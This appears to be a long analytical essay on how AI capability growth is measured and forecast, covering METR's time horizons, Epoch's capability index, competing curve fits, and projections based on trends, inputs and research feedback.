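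Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, came close to the maximum in little more than a year. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a collection of visual puzzles, also rose quickly. The best models solved only a few percent when it appeared in March 2025, and Google reported 84.6 percent for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. Scores on these tests can't rise much further, but the next models may still be far better.

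### One history on three scales

Suppose a capability index rises by 10 points a year, and each 10-point gain lets AI models complete tasks eight times as long. Each year's best model is also tested on the same benchmark. The figures in this table are invented.

| Year | Capability index | Benchmark score | Longest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 2% | 1 minute |
| 1 | 130 | 12% | 8 minutes |
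| 2 | 140 | 50% | 1.1 hours |
| 3 | 150 | 88% | 8.5 hours |
| 4 | 160 | 98% | 68 hours |

Whether AI progress is exponential depends on which quantity one measures. For the same models, the index follows a straight line, the benchmark score follows an S-curve, and the task length grows exponentially. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made a similar point about scales of intelligence in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016).

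Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability is the right one. On an ideal scale, each extra point would represent the same improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius represents the same warming. Task length doesn't seem to have this property. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could handle tasks of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, could handle tasks of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, that upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined.

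Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. Steady gains in ability would then produce exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can do. This is plausible, and it means that an exponential trend in task length may not reflect exponential growth in ability. The trend would still be real, and it would still matter to an employer who wants to know whether AI can do a day's work.

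### Two measures without a fixed maximum

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures capability by task length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of software and research tasks, then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half of the time. METR estimates it with a logistic curve, which can be written as

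P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50 percent. Demanding more reliability shortens the horizon considerably. For Opus 4.6, it is about 12 hours at 50 percent success and about 70 minutes at 80 percent. The 12 hours are a person's working time, and the model may need much less.

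The horizon has no fixed maximum, but METR must add longer tasks to keep measuring it as it grows. Lewis found that models solved about 6 percentage points more of METR's tasks with each doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a model that solves 82 percent of the tasks would solve all of them after about three more doublings.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

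score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch estimates all three from the scores of many models on overlapping sets of benchmarks. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones still distinguish the models, so C can keep rising.

The ECI's zero point is arbitrary. Lewis notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the scale and 150 on the current one. Percentage growth in the ECI is therefore meaningless, so the index cannot be exponential in the usual sense. One can only ask whether it gains points at a steady rate.

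### METR's time horizons

In January 2026, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The table gives 50 percent horizons for several models on both versions.

| Model | Released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
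| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

METR then fitted an exponential to the record-setting models. The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

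METR did not retest the oldest models, so the longest series on the new tasks still uses those models' old values. For the later periods, changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. Older models did worse on the new tasks than on the old ones, while newer models did better. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different range of difficulty.

In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake. Its method had penalised steep success curves too strongly, which made the fitted curves too shallow and the best models' horizons too long. The correction lowered recent 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*).

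### How reliable are the longest horizons?

The longest horizons are the least certain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30. METR had timed people on just five of those 31, and the other times are estimates. METR found that 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, for example, has an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR also tried several other reasonable ways to analyse the same results.

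| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Assume success on every task under 15 minutes | About 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only unpublished tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use only unpublished tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is strange because giving the model more successes shortens its horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by falling slowly, which makes it reach 50 percent at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can fall more steeply and reaches 50 percent at a shorter task length.

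These choices also affect the apparent speed of recent progress. GPT-5, released six months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 214 minutes. The standard estimate for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of about 3.4 months between the two models, while the lowest estimate in the table implies 10 months. Changing most of these choices affects earlier models much less, so it would weaken the evidence of a sudden speed-up in early 2026. It would not remove the long trend, which extends from a few minutes to several hours even with the lowest estimate.

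By May 2026, the tasks could no longer reliably measure the best models. METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, labels measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report that models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

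The newest results are consistent with continued exponential growth, since an increase from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September means a doubling roughly every four months. However, the tasks have changed again, so part of the increase could come from that change, as it did in January.

### Does a doubling always mean the same thing?

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-examines METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate from the data how difficulty rises with that time.

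One analysis found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The analysis predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 scores it used.

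Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend. They also estimated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons. METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability on its tasks, even where the number of minutes is misleading. Difficulty may not keep rising in the same way for tasks that take weeks.

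### The trend in the ECI

Epoch's index has also risen steadily. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the best score as 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 167 for September 2026. The index gained about 9.5 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and about 14 points a year from o1 to Astra.

The ECI and METR's time horizon show similar progress in different units. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points while the time horizon doubled nearly six times, or about once for every four points. At that ratio, an ECI gain of 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 3.5 months, close to the latest figure for METR's tasks.

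The agreement is encouraging, but the two measures are not fully independent. Both rely heavily on coding, mathematics and other problems whose answers a computer can check. The ECI's spacing also depends on the assumed logistic formula. Lewis points out that a different formula could fit the scores equally well and stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

### Has the time horizon already passed its inflection point?

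In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data did not support exponential growth. They took 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve to their time horizons in minutes. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025. If the curve is right, horizons were already gaining fewer minutes each month by the end of 2025.

METR had also considered a logistic curve but placed the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues compared their curves' errors with those of METR's exponential. The last column below shows the square root of each error, which is a typical miss in minutes.

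| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic looks much better than METR's exponential, but the test is biased towards it. Ge and colleagues fitted the logistic by minimising squared error in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Squared error in minutes gives the newest models far more weight. A 20 percent error for GPT-5 counts about 650 times as much as the same percentage error for GPT-4, whereas METR's method counts the two equally.

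Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair. They also tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to, and their models have more parameters than METR's. They describe continued exponential growth as plausible and present the logistic as an alternative worth considering, not as a rigorous forecast.

Their other model separates AI capability into two components. One is the base language model, which improves with more data and larger models. The other is reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in intermediate steps, for which OpenAI began training models explicitly with o1. The formula is

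h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where h is the time horizon and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. With logistic curves for both components, the base component has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning component in June 2026. The idea is similar to their theorem on products of logistic curves, in which growth continues for as long as some component is still improving.

Splitting AI progress into gains from base models and gains from reasoning is a reasonable account of how AI developed, but the data can barely separate the two. Almost every record-setting model after October 2024 used reasoning, so METR's results from then on show only the combined effect. The estimated inflection point for base models falls almost exactly when the direct evidence about them ends.

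### Testing the predicted ceiling

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so we can estimate the single logistic's ceiling and check it against later models. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The curve must therefore have been at about 100 minutes at its inflection point in June, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes.

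Opus 4.5 had already exceeded that level. METR had listed its horizon on the old tasks as 289 minutes, 11 days before the date on the preprint by Ge and colleagues, but the preprint's analysis did not include the model. The estimate's range, 110 to 1,268 minutes, was too wide for this model alone to refute the curve.

Later models make the case much stronger. They were tested on METR's newer tasks, which produced longer horizon estimates than the older tasks for some models tested on both. The largest increase was 55 percent, for GPT-5, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage to adjust for the change in tasks gives 310 minutes. The standard estimate for Opus 4.6 is 719 minutes, more than twice the adjusted ceiling, although the lowest alternative estimate is only 320 minutes. The 16-hour minimum for Mythos Preview is three times the adjusted ceiling, and a work week is nearly eight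 times.

The blogger Scott Alexander criticised the paper in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He compared it with solar forecasts that kept predicting growth would level off and United Nations projections that kept predicting falling birth rates would stabilise. The next AI model after the analysis was far above the fitted curve. Alexander accepts that every exponential must end, but points out that it need not end at the time of the analysis.

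His criticism of this curve has held up well. The error also matches Wagenvoort's simulations, in which logistic fits to early data usually put the ceiling too low. The 200-minute ceiling failed, but a much higher one is still possible.

Ge and colleagues later turned the preprint into a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In the abstract, they still claim that the inflection point has passed, and they also call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. They do not respond there to Alexander's criticism or discuss the newer measurements.

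### Four curves that fit equally well

A better statistical method may not settle the shape of AI progress. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) reanalysed METR's results with a Bayesian model that estimates task difficulty and AI models' ability together, and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability, measured on a scale that corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon.

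| Ability over time | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential |
| Quadratic | Superexponential |
| Power law | Slower or faster than exponential, depending on the data |
| Saturating | Levels off |

All four fit the past almost equally well, and their scores for predicting held-out results were too close to show which was best. The straight line implies a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95 percent range of 3.7 to 5.1 months. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the estimated date came almost entirely from the starting assumptions rather than the data.

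The power law could have represented growth that was slower than exponential from the start, but the data did not support that version. The data therefore show little evidence of a gradual slowdown so far, though the saturating curve allows for one soon after the data end.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, replied that the main analysis left out the oldest models. He guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period since 2019. When Moss added the older data, the four curves still scored about equally, but none fitted well around 2024, when the trend bends upwards. Moss did not test two straight lines joined at a break, the obvious way to represent that bend.

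Participants in the discussion also disagreed widely about 80 percent horizons. METR's figure was 42 minutes for the model Kwa took to be Opus 4.5. Moss's statistical model gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length and 5 minutes for a task chosen at random. Random tasks give a shorter horizon because some are unusually hard for their length. A statistician who works with METR agreed that random tasks were the right choice, but his horizons were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's result was so low because the model treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

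Overestimating models' horizons matters for judging what a model can do today, but much less for the shape of growth. If every model's horizon is too long by the same factor, correcting it moves the whole line down on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

In April 2026, Epoch tested the bend directly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures:

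- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools

Epoch compared eight curves on each measure. One was a single straight line, and another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. A third allowed one break, at whichever date fit the data best. The other five were smooth curves that could bend upwards, including an exponential and a hyperbola. The horizon was already on a logarithmic scale, so an exponential curve there means the horizon itself grows something like Kurzweil's double exponential.

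The researchers backtested each curve repeatedly, adding one observation each time, and ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models performed best. They showed a sudden jump for reasoning models, followed by growth two to three times as fast as for other models. Several smooth accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine the exact rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

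*WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate analysis, supports that exception. It converted WeirdML results into task lengths and found that one exponential fitted the whole period from June 2023 to February 2026, with a doubling time of roughly five months. This doubling time is less certain than METR's because a language model estimated how long the tasks would take people.

Epoch's backtests are stronger evidence than a fit to the complete record, but the researchers already knew about the rise of reasoning models when they chose to draw separate lines for them. The tests can show that growth was faster after 2024 than before, but they cannot rule out an S-curve still in its early phase, because none of the eight curves had a ceiling.

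Lewis suggests that a change in benchmarks could also explain the acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, and they separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older benchmarks. If the ECI does not correct for this perfectly, steady progress could appear to accelerate. METR's collection similarly combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and progress speeds up at about the point where models move from one group to the other. WeirdML is a single benchmark without such a transition, and it shows no acceleration.

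Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. Reasoning models appeared at almost the same time as the new benchmarks, so the timing fits both accounts. Epoch thinks WeirdML's tight restrictions may also prevent reasoning models from using their strengths, so results on that benchmark don't settle which account is right. It would help to test old and new models on a large set of tasks that distinguishes between models equally well at every level of difficulty.

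There is little sign that growth has continued to accelerate since the bend. Epoch estimated that the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. METR's doubling time was 89 days in January 2026 and 3.6 months, or about 110 days, in November. A single change of pace followed by steady growth therefore fits at least as well as continuous acceleration. Nagy and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in the long record of computing.

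### Which tasks does the trend describe?

The evidence for exponential growth comes mainly from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Checkable answers also help developers train models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks and works best when software can recognise success automatically. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way in fields where answers are harder to check.

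Even among measurable tasks, horizons differ greatly. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. It estimates that Claude 4.5 Sonnet has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. If horizons for screen-based tasks also doubled every four months, they would lag those for mathematics and software by about two years. The lag would be longer if they grew more slowly, and their growth rate cannot be inferred from their current length.

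METR's software tasks also differ from ordinary software work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences that METR acknowledges: a program scores every task, the AI never has to coordinate or compete with anyone, and few tasks limit its resources or penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the measurements provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. The trend is still informative, because a model that fails long, tidy tasks is unlikely to succeed at equally long, messy ones, but success on tidy tasks is much weaker evidence of success at work.

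In its November update, METR tried to reduce this gap with tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are good evidence that models are currently weak at such tasks, but one round of testing cannot show whether they are improving.

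Records from inside AI companies come closer to normal work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam examines data from OpenAI and Google and finds that models handle much shorter tasks there than METR's trend would suggest. The length of internal OpenAI tasks that models could complete with 80 percent success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend predicted. This is the most direct evidence that growth rates differ between tests and workplaces.

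Four months is a short period, though, and employees may give AI harder jobs as it improves. The measured horizon would then rise more slowly than the models' ability on any fixed set of jobs. To separate the two effects, a company could give each new model the same sample of real assignments.

For software, mathematics and similar problems with checkable answers, the length of tasks that AI models can complete appears to have grown exponentially from 2019 to late 2026, probably faster since 2024. There is no clear levelling off, but we can't use these measurements to locate a ceiling that models have not yet approached. For work that depends on judgment, nobody has comparable measurements over enough years to say what shape progress has taken.

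## How is AI capability projected forward, and what does each method assume?

Forecasters have four main ways to project AI capability. They can extend a measured trend, use the trend's age to estimate how long it will last, project the resources that drive it, or model how AI speeds up its own development. These methods can give very different dates even when they start from the same measurements.

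### Extending the trend

The simplest method assumes that the doubling time stays constant. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a 50 percent time horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so the wait until models can complete month-long tasks half of the time is

doubling time × log₂(167 / 16)

The logarithm is about 3.4, so the horizon has to double about 3.4 times. The last column of the table assumes that the 80 percent horizon is a tenth of the 50 percent horizon, roughly as it was for Claude Opus 4.6.

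| Doubling time | Wait from March 2026 | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | 14 months | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | 24 months | March 2028 | Early 2030 |

METR's more recent results fit the middle row best. If models could do about 40 hours of work in September 2026 and that time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours in about April 2027.

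The starting value matters less than the doubling time. If METR overstated the horizon of Mythos Preview by a factor of two, the target is only one doubling further away.

A ceiling makes little difference unless it is close to or below the 167-hour target. Suppose the horizon follows a logistic curve and currently doubles every four months. With a ceiling of 334 hours, it reaches the target in about 16 months, compared with 14 if there is no ceiling. With a ceiling of 200 hours it takes about 22 months, and with a ceiling below 167 hours it never reaches the target. Early data can't locate a ceiling, so the extrapolation relies on an untested assumption that there is none below 167 hours.

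The table shows the average date at which each curve shape reaches a 50 percent horizon in the Bayesian reanalysis from *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, with the 95 percent range in brackets. Some forecasters have used 125 years of human work as the threshold for fully automated coding.

| Growth in time horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
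| Superexponential (quadratic) | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The three growing curves fit the past about equally well, but their dates differ by 10 months for the first target and by 31 months for the second. If the required success rate on a randomly chosen task is 80 percent, the exponential does not reach the one-month mark until October 2030.

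The exponential now looks too slow. It projects a one-month horizon in September 2028, with a doubling every 4.3 months. That implies a horizon of 1.3 hours in March 2026, or about 6 hours if a month is counted as all 730 hours. Both are well below the 16 hours METR measured. One unusually strong model could explain part of this gap, but METR's later results make that less likely.

A January 2026 forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author now works at METR, had a similar problem. It put the longest horizon at the end of the year at about 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than 40. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours, and the author raised this slightly in case progress had sped up. After Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, the author raised the guess for December to more than 100. By September the best models had reached the top of the original range.

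The same author points out that long tasks are often easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully share fixing one small bug, but they can build different parts of an online shop. If AI agents learn to split up projects and keep good notes, a model that can handle 80-hour tasks might manage much longer ones. The horizon would then grow superexponentially even if ability rose at a steady rate. However, dividing a six-month project cleanly might take a person two months.

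The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of curve. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that, by the end of 2026, time horizons at 50 percent reliability would be years to decades for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90 percent reliability, it predicted horizons of only hours or days for the same tasks.

Extending an exponential for many years assumes that new methods will arrive in time to replace exhausted ones, which is the central transcendentalist assumption. Extending it for a year or two requires a much weaker assumption, and realists can accept it too. Backtests on other technologies suggest that such forecasts become unreliable when they look further ahead than the data go back. The AI data go back seven years for the whole trend, but less than three for the faster growth since 2024.

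### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, proposes that people who don't claim to know what drives AI progress default to Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In his example, another eruption of a geyser within the hour is quite likely if a sign beside it dates the last one to ten minutes ago, but very unlikely if the date is 100,000 years ago.

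Alexander dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. Suppose we are observing it at a random moment in its life, so that the share of its life already past is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100 percent. The trend will end within two years only if its total life is less than nine years, which means that more than 7/9 of it is over. The chance of that is

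1 − 7/9 = 22 percent

This corresponds to a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a trend now seven years old lasts at least t years in total is (7/t)^a, with a equal to 1. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI. The value of a makes a large difference:

| Value of a | Median remaining life | Mean remaining life | Chance of a break within two years |
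|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 years | Infinite | 22% |
| 2 | 2.9 years | 7 years | 40% |

Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average". The 22 percent chance of a break is correct if he means the median, but the chance is 40 percent if he means the arithmetic mean.

The starting date matters even more. The next table keeps a at 1 and counts from each date to 2026.

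| Start of the trend | Chance of a break within two years |
|---|---|
| 1945, the beginning of rapid growth in computing | 2% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 18% |
| 2019 | 22% |
| 2024, when several measures of AI progress sped up | 50% |

Alexander describes the rule as a way to predict when a trend will next change shape, based on the time since its last change. By that definition, 2024 is at least as good a starting date as 2019. The next change could also be an acceleration, so if the chance of a change is 50 percent, the chance of a slowdown is lower.

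The assumption that the question is being asked at a random moment is also doubtful, because people started asking how long AI progress would last when it became impressive. A better default might come from other technologies, such as the 20-year average that AI Impacts found for periods of progress, though those cases are not a random sample either.

Lindy's law is consistent with the realist view that every trend ends, but it does not specify a ceiling. In practice, it is closer to the transcendentalist view, because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts an imminent slowdown. Alexander's argument is a good reply to people who expect a slowdown only because all exponentials end, but the 22 percent figure depends too much on arbitrary choices to use as a forecast.

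### Projecting the inputs

AI models have improved because companies trained them with more computing power, or compute, and found ways to use it more efficiently. Forecasters can project each input separately and ask when it will run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of past growth, many from Epoch AI.

| Input | Growth per year |
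|---|---|
| Compute used to train a notable model | 4 to 5 times |
| Total capacity of AI chips | 3.3 times |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2 to 3 times |
| Revenue of AI companies | About 3 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3 times, with estimates from 1.5 to 10 |

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If it triples, a company can train an equally good model with a third of the compute.

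Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency gives "effective compute". In Epoch's data, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold, which should add about 17 points a year. The index has recently gained about 14 points a year, so growth in compute and efficiency accounts for the trend fairly well.

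The same calculation shows what a compute shortage might do. The last column uses the past ratio of roughly four index points per doubling of METR's time horizon.

| Growth in compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Index points per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 3 times | 17 | 3 months |
| 3.3 times | 3 times | 15 | 3 months |
| 2 times | 3 times | 12 | 4 months |
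| None | 3 times | 7 | 7 months |
| None | 1.5 times | 3 | 18 months |

If compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow by more than half but not stop. However, algorithmic improvement might slow too. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until a company has enough compute to exploit it, so capability would eventually stop rising if compute did. Researchers also need compute for experiments, which took up about 90 percent of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024.

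Growth in training compute will almost certainly slow. Training compute has grown faster than the total capacity of AI chips, so the largest training runs have used more time or a larger share of the world's chips. At the rates in the table, that share would double about every two years, and it cannot exceed 100 percent. Growth in training compute must eventually fall to the growth rate of chip capacity, but this slowdown would barely affect the index.

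Money and electricity are more serious limits. A company that spent $50 billion a year on compute and tripled its spending every year would be spending about $4 trillion a year after four years, a few percent of the world's output. Cheaper chips would delay this problem, but investors would still have to expect enormous revenue. Data centres also need electricity and planning permission. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

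Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of data will limit AI progress. Some think that most of what looks like algorithmic progress is better data, and that filtering a fixed collection of text can help only once. Others think a shortage need not limit progress, because better algorithms let models learn more from the same data. Companies can also create new practice problems for reinforcement learning, perhaps with AI doing much of the work.

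Reinforcement learning might cause a separate slowdown. When it used only 1 percent of training compute, a company could increase it tenfold at little extra cost. Once it uses half, its share can at most double, and after that it can grow only as fast as total compute. If this temporary expansion caused the faster progress since 2024, the time horizon should return to doubling about every seven months, perhaps in 2026 or 2027. Neither METR's results nor Epoch's index showed this slowdown by autumn 2026, but it may still come, since companies don't publish how much of their compute goes to reinforcement learning.

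Input-based projection is the method closest to the realist view, since it is based on the limits of a particular technology. But its assumption that algorithmic efficiency will keep tripling is closer to the transcendentalist view, because it depends on a steady supply of discoveries nobody has made yet.

### When does AI research feed on itself?

If AI helps researchers find better algorithms, those algorithms produce better AI, which helps the researchers further. This feedback can make growth superexponential, but only if it outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

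Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model of research. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. What matters is how the speed of improvement, measured as the absolute gain in A per year, responds when A rises by 1 percent:

- If it rises by less than 1 percent, percentage growth slows down.
- If it rises by exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential.
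- If it rises by more than 1 percent, growth is superexponential, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration".

In industries from farming to semiconductors, the response without help from AI has been well below 1 percent. AI adds a second route, in which higher efficiency produces more capable models and those models do more research. With both routes included, the condition for acceleration becomes

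r × u × s > 1

Here r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort, u is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on Epoch's index, and s is the number of index points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). Cunningham and colleagues put s at about 6.5. They put r at about 1 because research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Each index point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

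They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent per index point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive by spring 2026. Studies had found no clear benefit in early 2025, when the index was around 16 points lower, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point. They think the staff's fourfold figure is very likely too high, so on this estimate the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.

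The result is fragile, though. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate in their survey, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, below 9 percent. If most of the productivity gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, the current figure is nearer 17 percent, above the original threshold. Other corrections would strengthen the result. Research effort has probably grown faster since companies began running large numbers of coding agents, which would lower r, and a faster engineer speeds up only part of the research. In a note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors call the estimate a very loose first draft and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

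Feedback still amplifies improvements when the product r × u × s is below 1. With u at 9 percent, the product is about 0.56, so a 1 percent improvement leads to a further 0.56 percent, then 0.31 percent and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar "reproduction number" and concludes that fast progress doesn't prove that AI research has become self-amplifying. Research could also have become self-amplifying without visible acceleration.

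Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. Suppose training requires two processes and AI can improve only one. As that process becomes almost free, the other accounts for nearly all of the cost, and further improvements to the first barely reduce the total. AI might also become much better at algorithms and other problems with checkable answers without improving as fast at ordinary work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term.

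### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, builds this feedback into dated forecasts. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, the project described three ways to estimate when this will happen, based on time horizons, company revenue and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

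The uplift method extrapolates (uplift − 1), which is zero when AI doesn't help. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the level needed for an automated coder at 20. So (uplift − 1) has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If uplift were only 1.04, which he considers roughly a lower limit, the same calculation would give about 2030.

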